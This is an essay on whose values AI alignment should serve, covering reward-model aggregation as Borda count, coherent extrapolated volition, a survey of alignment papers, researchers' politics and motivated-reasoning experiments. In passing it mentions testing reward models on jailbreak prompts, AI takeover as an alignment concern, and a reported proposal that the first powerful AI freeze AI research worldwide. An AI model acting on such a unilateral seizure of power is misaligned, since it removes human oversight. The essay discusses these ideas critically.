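The best defense of the division is that a lot of technical work doesn't depend on contested values. Gabriel himself distinguishes a minimal kind of alignment, which avoids unsafe outcomes, from the more ambitious aim of giving AI the best values. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) asked whose values researchers had in mind in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* One reader replied that there was plenty of easier work to do first, since "nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death". Miller answered that some groups do favor human extinction, and that researchers who study only one user or all of humanity will overlook conflicts between families,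 companies and countries. The reader has the stronger case on extinction, since a researcher who ignores the few people who want it has made only a very small political choice. But Miller's point about overlooked conflicts holds up better, because most of what a chatbot does falls somewhere between pleasing one person and keeping humanity alive.

Even technical priorities can involve disagreement about values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that researchers call alignment: making AI do its tasks reliably, keeping it from harming society, and preventing it from taking over. These goals can conflict. Researchers who worry about misinformation want language models to make fewer false statements. Researchers who worry about a takeover may object, because a more accurate model is also more capable, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad. Much of this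 disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a takeover is. But some of it is about which harms matter most, and calling the work "technical" makes that part harder to notice.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) goes further and argues that alignment is mainly a problem of governance. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from past arrests. Police, developers and residents want different things from it, and the residents it affects most have the least power to correct it. He also complains that merely labeling part of the problem "normative" gives nobody a way to solve it. This is a fair complaint about the label, and it is also a reason for someone in the field to work on the normative problem.

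### Values that carry party labels

Even a forum that bans only partisan disputes faces this problem, because some disagreements about values are clearly related to party. In April 2025, Gallup gave more than 2,000 American adults a list of 23 values and asked them to choose up to three that were most important to them personally. Gallup's *'Family' Top Value for Americans* reports that 48% of Republicans chose faith, compared with 21% of independents and 11% of Democrats.

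In a 2026 poll, Gallup instead asked which values the country most needs, and found gaps of about the same size. *Aligned, but with whom?* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that 46% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats chose patriotism, while 10% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose equality.

Respondents could choose only three values, so these figures don't show that Democrats reject patriotism or that Republicans reject equality. Other values may just have seemed more urgent. There was also broad agreement in the 2025 survey, where more than eight in ten Americans called respect, family, trustworthiness and freedom important. A developer can probably try to make a chatbot trustworthy without making a political choice.

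A chatbot can look partisan when it has to rank values. Suppose a teacher asks it to suggest three values for a school motto. If it tends to offer equality and leave out patriotism, the list will look Democratic to many people, and the opposite list will look Republican, even if the developers never thought about parties. To check whether their chatbot favors one list, they would have to discuss a partisan subject, which a strict norm of avoiding politics would prevent.

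### How pooled ratings settle a disagreement

Developers might hope to avoid ranking values themselves by using other people's ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Nobody has to write down any values, and every rater counts equally.

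However, this is preference aggregation, or combining many people's rankings or ratings into one, and there are many ways to do that. Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong, and 100 raters compare three answers. Answer x declines to discuss it, answer y lays out the main positions, and answer z gives an opinion. Sixty raters want the chatbot to stay out of it as far as possible, so they rank the answers x, y, z. The other 40 want a real reply, so they rank them y, z, x.

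| Answer | Raters who prefer it to the alternatives | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x: decline | 60% (over y), 60% (over z) | 60% |
| y: lay out the positions | 40% (over x), 100% (over z) | 70% |
| z: give an opinion | 40% (over x), 0% (over y) | 20% |

In a majority vote, x would win, because 60 raters prefer it to y and 60 prefer it to z. But the reward model gives the highest score to y.

This follows from a theorem about how reward models learn. The standard method assumes that each answer has a single score, u, and that the chance of a rater preferring x to y is e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)). Engineers then find the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, these scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer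 it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives, as in the last column of the table.

Borda count is an old voting rule that awards points by rank. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Here x gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, y gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and z gets 40 × 1 = 40. If the larger group has n of the 100 raters instead of 60, x gets 2n points and y gets n + 2(100 − n) = 200 − n. So x wins only if 2n > 200 − n, or n > 66⅔, which means the larger group needs at least 67 raters.

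With x fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for y and −1.24 for z. The formula then predicts that 58% of raters prefer y to x, but only 40% do. The prediction is too high because all 100 raters prefer y to z, which raises y's score, and the formula uses that same score to compare y with x.

The result depends heavily on choices that look like routine engineering. Nobody ranks z first, but if the developer had left it out, x would have beaten y by 60 to 40. The developer could also have made x win by showing raters x against y more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives them a reason to do so. If 21 of the 60 raters who prefer x to y pretended to prefer z to y, y would drop to 119 points and x would win with 120.

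The theorem shows that a developer who pools ratings in the standard way has adopted a particular voting rule, probably without discussing it, and another rule would have served the same raters differently. It doesn't show that y is the wrong answer. A sensible person could easily prefer y because nobody ranks it last, while x is the worst outcome for 40 people. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and tend to score similar answers alike, so they may not follow Borda count exactly, although Siththaranjan and colleagues found a close match in a small simulation.

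Ratings of this kind also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information low, so the chatbot gives less of it. Poorer students may then lose their chance of going to college so that the majority can avoid a small annoyance.

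A developer could instead try to maximize average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always work out average benefit from comparisons alone. A rater who slightly prefers an answer and one who desperately needs it both make the same choice. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but it would also reward those who exaggerate. The researchers also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

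No rule for combining individual rankings is perfectly neutral. Gabriel notes that economists since Kenneth Arrow have proved many impossibility theorems, which show that any rule for combining rankings consistently violates at least one mild and reasonable-looking condition. Some rules can still be better than others, but someone has to decide which condition to give up, and people who would lose under one rule may have good reasons to want another.

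### Choosing which errors to accept

Developers would have to make some value judgments even if everyone agreed on the goals. No test of an AI system is perfect, so before releasing a system they must decide how many mistakes, and which kinds, they can accept. That decision depends on how bad each mistake would be, which no test can measure. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

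Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. The model trained only on harmlessness did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary questions. A model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time and identified the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 68% of the time.

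Siththaranjan and colleagues improved the trade-off by building models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters would disagree about it. They judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The best version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time and still identified the helpful one 66% of the time. So a technical method can make a value conflict smaller. But judging answers by the bottom of the range gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least, and a developer has to decide whether that is a good idea.

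The usual objection to the argument from inductive risk is that scientists can avoid such decisions by reporting the error rates and letting someone else choose. This works fairly well for the researchers who ran the experiment, since they published all these numbers and had no product to sell. It doesn't work for a company, where someone has to pick one model to release. Reporting an error rate arguably also requires deciding that the measurement is good enough, but that decision is usually uncontroversial.

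A better objection is that a value judgment need not be political. Few people mind how a developer balances two kinds of spelling mistake. The balance becomes a question of authority when different mistakes harm different people. For example, a chatbot that refuses too many medical questions harms patients, while one that answers too many questions about poisons may harm someone else. The argument from inductive risk therefore shows that values enter technical work almost everywhere, but it gives researchers a reason to discuss politics only in some places.

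### What people would want if they knew more

Another way to avoid choosing between people's values is to ask what they would want if they understood more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

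This is probably the most serious attempt to keep politics out of value specification. The programmers don't have to take a side in any current dispute, and Yudkowsky insists that they are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else. Critch recalled that the proposal was meant to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting point. It would also deal well with disagreements that come from ignorance. If two people disagree about the minimum wage only because one is wrong about its effects, they would agree once both knew them.

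However, the AI would need weights for the disagreements that remained. Yudkowsky writes that agreement is "not a simple question of a majority vote", and that a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would win whenever they cared more than six times as much. But the essay gives no formula, so somebody would have to supply one. The AI would also give less weight to wishes that contradict each other, and to wishes that people today could not understand. And it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, a rule that is familiar from constitutions and that people who want rapid change often dislike.

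Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days after writing them. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt, and decided that extrapolated humanity should choose its own rules for settling disagreements. This reduces the programmers' influence, but the AI still needs a way to tell what humanity would choose before humanity has chosen it. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers pick the starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different results. The programmers also decide whose wishes count. His version consults everyone now alive, so animals and future generations matter only as far as living people care about them.

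The wishes might also fail to agree. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to stop if the predictions became too chaotic, then either shut down or call a programmer. This is prudent, but it returns the question of authority to the programmer.

People would also probably still have reason to fight. Someone who trusts the method might be content to wait for the result, but someone whose religion values obedience above cleverness may not want to be governed by what a cleverer version of humanity would think. Yudkowsky answers that if a moral truth is so clear that any open-minded person would accept it, the extrapolation will find it. That will reassure people who already think open-minded reflection is the right test, but even they might fight over who checks the answer. One commenter on Miller's post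 imagined an AI that correctly works out what humanity would want, only for someone in Google's anti-bias department to override the result because it looks too Western.

Nobody can run the method yet, so developers can't use it to decide how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. Its most useful idea for now may be the modest one in the story of Fred, which is to check whether people disagree about facts before assuming they disagree about values.

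### Following the user

A more practical proposal is to let each user decide. A chatbot that follows its user's intent can help a Democrat write a speech for gun control and a Republican write one against it, and its developer doesn't need an opinion about guns. This also avoids the problem with the 100 raters, because 60 of them could have a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion and the other 40 could have one that lays out the positions. This approach works well for a large share of what people ask chatbots to do, and it removes more politics than any other method here.

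Having an AI follow its user's intent doesn't remove the political choice entirely. As Gabriel points out, people can intend to hurt themselves or others, or intend something because they are badly misinformed, so an AI that always did what its user intended would sometimes do terrible things. Developers therefore set limits, and they need values to decide where the limits go. Intent also gives little guidance on moral questions. A user who asks whether abortion is wrong intends to get an answer, but that intent doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give.

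The word "user" becomes less clear when several people depend on the same system. Miller describes a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. He also describes an AI that advises an army platoon. The Pentagon bought it to win battles with few avoidable casualties, but it learns from a lieutenant and some sergeants, who are also concerned about their careers. Its advice also affects ordinary soldiers and several thousand civilians who have no say in it.

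One commenter replied that it is fine for such systems to serve their buyers, because the real danger is the much more powerful AI that laboratories build without a buyer in mind. Another proposed that an AI should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other international human rights law. A third pointed out that governments follow human rights law so loosely that a machine that followed it strictly would transform the world, which some people might call an alignment failure.

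The second commenter's proposal resembles Gabriel's own preference for human direction within widely accepted moral limits. It is a reasonable compromise, and a developer could adopt it without joining any party. But it gives power to whoever counts as the relevant authority, and people in a family or a civil war may disagree about who that is.

### Waiting for better AI

Some people would rather postpone the question until AI can help answer it. Gabriel describes a proposal for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its moral views, perhaps with the help of more powerful systems. A good reason to wait is that earlier societies accepted injustices that now seem obvious, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. An AI might also notice contradictions in people's views or common ground they had missed.

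But an AI that helps with moral questions needs some values to begin with. A commenter on Miller's post suggested that once a superintelligent AI is aligned with humanity as a whole, it can resolve the smaller conflicts. The commenter also listed some difficulties, including whether small children's values should count equally and whether people who have thought more about ethics should count for more. Researchers would have to settle these questions before they could align an AI with humanity as a whole, so they could leave only the smaller conflicts to the AI.

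By another commenter's second-hand account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had instead concluded by 2022 that there was no time to solve the problem of values, and that the first very powerful AI should freeze AI research everywhere until people had solved it. The freeze would keep the final choice of values open, but it would also be one of the largest exercises of power in history, and governments would certainly want to know who had authorized it.

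Developers of current systems can't wait, because their chatbots are already answering questions. If people ask those chatbots for moral advice, the values developers choose in the meantime may also influence the later reflection. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) is fairly hopeful about such advice. A person reasons from one life, with one income and one upbringing, while a language model has learned from the writing of rich and poor, conservatives and progressives. Neuman suggests this might give it a "view from everywhere", and that it could at least compare principles and find inconsistencies.

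He also describes how it could go wrong. Training rewards a calm tone, respect for all perspectives and a recommendation to compromise, so a model can produce a moderate answer that sounds wise but hides people's incompatible values. Users could mistake this answer for a consensus. Neuman thinks the usual training methods "contain an unavoidable political philosophy", because someone chooses the raters and the principles. If he is right, researchers who postpone the question until AI can help will be consulting a system that already contains somebody's answer.

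Koenfucius asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether a superintelligence could find the objectively best policies for a country. Claude replied that a superintelligence could predict the effects of policies far better, but could not tell a president whether equality should outrank patriotism. Many philosophers would agree. Others believe there are moral facts, which a sufficiently intelligent system might discover. A developer can train a chatbot to give either answer, or to say the matter is open, and each answer implies something different about how much authority users should give the machine.

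## What alignment papers and surveys of researchers show

Specifying an AI's values usually requires a political choice, but researchers can at least state which choice they made. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for such statements. Most do not define "values", and nearly all leave out whose values the AI should follow.

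### How 94 papers treat human values

Smart and colleagues, half of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, started from four papers, each cited more than 1,000 times, that helped establish the practice of training chatbots on human ratings. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and discarded any that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two members of the team then read each paper and answered the same questions about it, including whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences (what people choose) or as principles (ideals such as truth or human rights).

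| Finding | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition or description of values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| No specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91% | 80.1% | 0.302 |
| Utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| Values treated as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |

Utility maximization means representing what people want as a single score and training the AI to make that score as high as possible. In a typical paper, people or another model choose the better of two answers, and the researchers treat these choices as evidence of human values. Projects that used people to choose usually had fewer than 100 of them, although one had about 13,000.

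Some authors were more careful. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the original four, acknowledges that the method aligns the model with a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Few other papers include such a statement, and lack of space can't be the reason, since it takes only one sentence.

### How far to trust the counts

The last column of the table shows that the annotators often disagreed. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers would agree on about 67% of them (0.79² + 0.21²). The annotators agreed on 75%, only about a quarter of the way from 67% to 100%. The study's kappa, averaged over the pairs of annotators, is 0.221.

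That is low for a yes-or-no question, but the question is harder than it sounds. If a researcher writes that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless, reasonable annotators could disagree about whether the sentence defines values or just lists three of them.

The main findings hold despite this problem, but they are less precise. The annotators disagreed about definitions in 25% of the papers. Even if the study wrongly counted all of those among the 79% without a definition, 54% of the papers would still lack one. By the same reasoning, at least 71% named no group. Some of the study's other results are too unreliable to use. For example, it reports that 53% of papers treat values as unchanging, but the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

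The study also has reporting errors. The text gives an average agreement of around 85%, but the figures in its table average 70%. It also reports that 29 papers gave the number of raters and that 77% of the papers using human raters did not. Both figures can be right only if about 126 papers used human raters (29 ÷ 0.23), but there were only 94 papers.

A bigger problem is that three of the four papers the team started from have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them will naturally discuss preferences often. Smart and colleagues concede that the figure for utility maximization is unsurprising, because the usual training method has it built in. The 82% and the 87% therefore describe one branch of alignment research, and a sample that started from papers on machine ethics would probably look different. The choice of starting papers matters less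 for the missing definitions, because researchers who use human feedback can still say which humans they mean.

The annotators are also critics of the field. They think it has borrowed a narrow view of human nature from economics, and they want it to learn from anthropology instead. Their views may make them quicker to treat a partial definition as no definition. They acknowledge that their survey isn't objective and that another annotator might answer differently. Researchers who favor preference-based methods could annotate the same papers, which would be the obvious remedy.

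An earlier review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), supports part of the result. The reviewers found their papers through a database search rather than through citations to the same four, and still criticised definitions of value alignment as "diverse and often shallow". Their review can't confirm the 79%, because they selected papers that tried to define value alignment. One person also did all the coding, and the review includes no papers from after November 2023.

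McKinlay and colleagues' review of 172 papers shows that computer scientists haven't ignored disagreement about values. Combining different people's values and reconciling different ethical systems were recurring subjects, and the attention given to each broad theme stayed roughly constant over the years. The review's definition of value alignment includes balancing "conflicting ethical and political demands", but it doesn't cover who should do the balancing, because papers about AI governance were left for another analysis.

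Interest in plural values has grown since most of these papers appeared. Smart and colleagues describe a "pluralist turn" toward methods that accommodate different viewpoints. The newer work they cite includes a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, which argues that tests of whether a model matches a particular culture's values are unreliable. LaCroix's 2026 argument that alignment is mainly a problem of governance belongs to the same trend. Smart and colleagues think that even the recent work on pluralism keeps the old economic framework. They may be right, but they didn't measure this, because their sample ends in 2024. Repeating their count on papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether researchers now name a group more often.

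### Why researchers leave the question out

Political avoidance is one of at least four possible explanations for these omissions. The phrase "human values" offends nobody, while an author who names a group has to make a political argument for that choice.

The first is division of labor. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 OpenAI paper in which Burns and colleagues wrote that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people could supply enough feedback. Gabriel's objections to this division still apply, but these researchers clearly noticed the question and gave a reason for postponing it, which is different from being too uncomfortable to mention it.

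Cost and convenience probably explain more. A rater can choose between two answers in seconds, and that choice can be used directly for training. Finding out what a community values could take months and might produce an essay rather than training data. Some researchers in the sample had replaced human raters with language models because people were too expensive, slow or unreliable. Many others reused Anthropic's public ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which means relying on the judgment of raters they may know nothing about.

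Companies also have commercial reasons to be vague. A model is easier to market as "aligned with human values" than as aligned with the company's contractors, and the vaguer claim may be enough to win a customer. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that method.

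LessWrong's norm of avoiding politics seems a weak explanation for most of the sample. The papers come from a large international field, and one team trained its model on Chinese laws and texts about morality. These researchers may have political taboos of their own, but they are unlikely to have learned them from a 2007 blog post. The norm could still matter for the smaller group of authors who learned alignment on the forums.

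Someone could test this by comparing authors with and without ties to LessWrong who publish on similar subjects. If the norm is responsible, authors with ties should be less likely to say whose values they follow, and the gap should be widest on topics that divide political parties. If cost is the obstacle, authors should omit this information just as often when raters are judging summaries of news articles, and should start including it once public datasets come with details about the raters. If commercial incentives are responsible, the same researchers should become vaguer after moving from a university to a company. If the explanation is division of labor, other people should be doing the other half of the work, and authors should cite them.

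Interviews and early drafts would be even better evidence, because they could show whether authors wrote a passage about whose values to follow and then cut it. Even then, the explanations may be hard to separate, because "that's a question for philosophers" could be an author's real reason for skipping the subject or an excuse for avoiding it.

### The politics of alignment researchers

In spring 2024, AE Studio, an alignment research company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, while only four people called themselves conservative. The others chose various labels, and many wrote in their own. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment, about 80% were progressive and two people were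 conservative, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

These respondents aren't a random sample of the field, because AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who don't read those sites had little chance to take part. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, and the most popular recipient among alignment researchers was AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money at the time. One respondent, who wasn't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher, admitted that the donation was a strong motive. AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp.

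Still, the bias would have to be very large to hide a sizable conservative minority. Four of 125 is about 3%. If conservatives were half as likely as everyone else to respond, their true share would be about 6%.

Surveys of the surrounding communities show similar results. In the 2024 survey that LessWrong users ran themselves, 279 people took part, half as many as the year before. Of the 258 who chose a political label, 36% were liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat and 5% conservative. This is only indirect evidence about alignment researchers, because fewer than a quarter of the respondents fully considered themselves part of the alignment community.

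Among the 3,567 people who completed the *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. In 2024, the figures were about 70% and 4.5%, but fewer people took part. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that roughly 1,850 people answered that year's questions about causes. The small shift to the right may therefore reflect who stopped answering rather than a change in people's views.

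Conservatives are rare in all of these groups, but the groups don't share one ideology. For example, the many libertarians on LessWrong presumably disagree with the social democrats about taxes. None of the surveys shows whether the imbalance affects anyone's research.

### How a contested premise could look neutral

Berg and colleagues also gave alignment researchers a questionnaire about moral values. Respondents scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty, social stability and respect for authority. Their scores on liberty were spread out. These results suggest a way political similarity could distort value specification, but nobody has tested this hypothesis on alignment researchers.

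Suppose a team is writing instructions for people who will rate a chatbot's advice. One sample question comes from a 17-year-old who wants to leave the family's church against the parents' wishes. The team tells raters to prefer answers that protect the teenager's wellbeing and freedom to choose. Its members argue for an hour about how strongly the chatbot should warn of a family quarrel, so the discussion feels thorough. But nobody on the team thinks a 17-year-old owes parents obedience for its own sake, so nobody suggests an answer that gives obedience any weight. Because the team never considered the idea, it doesn't know it has made a choice. A religious parent might find the instructions plainly partisan, even though they look like common sense to everyone who wrote them.

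An avoidance norm would make this problem worse, because a team member who noticed the premise would have to bring up politics to say so. In the AE Studio survey, most alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. People who misjudge their colleagues' opinions about their own specialty could easily also misjudge how many strangers share their moral premises.

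However, nearly half of the alignment researchers surveyed did not call themselves progressive, and those who did can still read conservative writers or imagine what a religious parent would say. More than 55% of respondents also wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, which suggests they knew something was missing. A premise can also be correct even if many people reject it.

Researchers could test the hypothesis fairly easily by giving alignment teams and a politically mixed panel the same rating instructions and asking both to mark every premise a reasonable person might reject. If the hypothesis is right, the alignment teams should mostly miss the premises that conservatives on the panel mark. Whether politically mixed teams produce better research is a separate question, which researchers have studied in other fields.

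### The conservative case for alignment

AE Studio responded to its own survey by trying to win over conservatives. It published *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) on LessWrong shortly after Donald Trump's election victory. The post describes months of meetings with Republican lawmakers, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. It opens with a reminder that "politics is the mind-killer" and then discusses party politics at length.

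The company argued that conservatives want to preserve what civilization has built, and that alignment research is meant to keep a powerful technology from destroying it. It also argued that alignment needn't slow progress, because some methods might make AI both safer and more capable. It said the United States can't win a race with China by building AI it can't control, since an unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. The company therefore favored light regulation and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

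AE Studio reports that Republicans were receptive, especially once someone had explained how little engineers understand the inner workings of AI models. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account of its meetings. The company also had something to gain, as it acknowledges in a footnote, because it was asking the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment, which it works on.

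The post is mostly about how to present alignment to Republicans and says little about which values an AI should have. But it takes a position on the authority question by calling for AI that stays under American control and serves American interests. People in other countries might reasonably object to that. The post also contrasts Trump's worries about AI with what it calls Kamala Harris's "DEI-flavored 'existential to who' comments" about AI risk. "To whom?" is a version of the authority question, much like the "Friendly to who?" that Yudkowsky found so irritating. Here the question had become associated with one party, which made it easy to dismiss.

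One commenter accepted that aligning AI with a single group was "not ideal" but thought it was probably inevitable, because one person's instructions are much easier to specify than the good of all humanity. Another doubted this, arguing that groups rarely have a clear ideology to copy and that developers make current models behave by using corrections from many people with different opinions. The same commenter added that the people who build and test these models have very unusual attitudes.

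Others objected to the language about China. One wrote a dialogue in which two drivers play chicken, each sure that he can turn in time, while a third man is called naive for suggesting that they not play. Someone replied that China had shown no interest in racing. Supporters of the post worried more about polarization. They feared that if only Democrats took up AI safety, the issue would become partisan, as climate change did, and they thought that making a conservative case for it early might prevent this.

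Readers also argued about why there were so few conservatives. One blamed the community's rules about using people's preferred pronouns. Another thought LessWrong's early hostility to religion was a likelier cause. A third approved of that hostility but wanted members to resist the bad ideas of other political camps too, and suggested a quick test, which was to name three wrong and stupid things the average Democrat believes and guess how readers would react to a post listing them. Much of the thread then became a long argument about transgender identity that barely mentioned AI, which makes it a very strong example for defenders of the avoidance norm. But the argument stayed fairly polite, and one participant remarked that at least one of the two people disagreeing was probably "being mindkilled a bit", without claiming to know which.

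Two LessWrong members later made a conservative case about what an AI should value. They argued that proposals such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition treat disagreement as something to dissolve, although conflict between values is part of what gives life meaning. They concluded that an aligned AI should help communities keep their institutions and work through their own disputes. One critic replied that powerful AI would sweep away existing norms regardless of what anyone preferred, because people who refused to adapt would lose out economically. Another said that Yudkowsky only predicted that many disagreements would fade, and designed his proposal to cope if they don't. Whether or not the two writers were right, they questioned a premise that many readers had probably never thought of as political. The hypothesis about political similarity would lead us to expect this from conservatives.

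## Experiments on how political identity affects reasoning

A team whose members share the same politics could still write fair instructions for a chatbot if they weighed evidence fairly. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay claimed that politics can stop even good scientists from doing so. Psychologists have since tested a version of this claim in which people who are good with numbers are the most biased.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

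The surprising version comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented experiment and asked what it showed. For some participants, the experiment was a trial of a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
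| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). Participants didn't see the last column, and without it they could easily conclude that the cream works, because 223 is by far the largest number in the table. It is about three times the number of users who got worse (75) and about twice the number of people who got better without the cream (107), but the second comparison is misleading because the two groups differ in size.

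Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime. The arithmetic was identical in every version, but liberal Democrats would generally welcome one answer about guns and conservative Republicans the other.

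Each participant also took a short test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. If people disagree about gun control because they misunderstand the evidence, numerate people should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues expected them to disagree more because of identity-protective cognition, motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. They argued that one citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose friends or even work. So people benefit from believing what their friends believe, and numerate people are better equipped to do so.

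Overall, 59% of people drew the wrong conclusion from the table, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, and 75% of those with the highest numeracy scores (seven or more out of nine) got it right. Only 57% of people with similar scores got the gun question right.

The main result was that partisans expected to like the right answer about guns were more likely to get the table right than partisans expected to dislike it, and that this gap was larger among more numerate people. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

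When the data showed that the ban reduced crime, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely to get the answer right than a less numerate one. Among conservative Republicans, the equivalent gap was only about 3 points. Numerate partisans apparently checked the arithmetic only when they disliked the answer that seemed right at first.

This is a clever experiment, but the evidence that the gap grows with numeracy was not very precise. The estimated growth was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and about half of those people read about guns. That leaves roughly 55 people near the top of the scale, split between two versions of the question and two political camps.

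### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies have found some bias toward welcome answers, but few have found that the bias grows with numeracy. The original authors suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were too small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They gave each person a table with the original numbers, about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

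People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The plausible range was about 5 to 14 points, so the bias is probably real. It was the same size for people with high and low numeracy. Numerate people did better by the same margin whether or not the right answer suited their politics.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way, with a bias of 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest. The difference could easily be chance, since each topic had only about a fifth of the sample, but it doesn't support the idea that skill makes partisans more biased. The results resembled the original ones only on higher taxes, and that pattern could also be chance.

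Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier attempts by other teams to replicate the finding that bias grows with numeracy. One team, in Australia, replicated it, six studies failed to, and three had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), one of the six, found a general bias but no growth with numeracy. Persson and colleagues' 2021 replication is among the three with mixed results. According to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), it had 3,000 participants and a plan registered in advance, and it found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of ideology.

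Yu and Opfer's own experiment is harder to interpret. They gave 1,000 Americans the skin-cream or gun question, after asking what each person expected the cream or the ban to do. Numeracy strengthened the effect of these expectations but not the effect of political identity. The more numerate people were, the more likely they were to be right when the data matched their expectations, and the less likely when it didn't.

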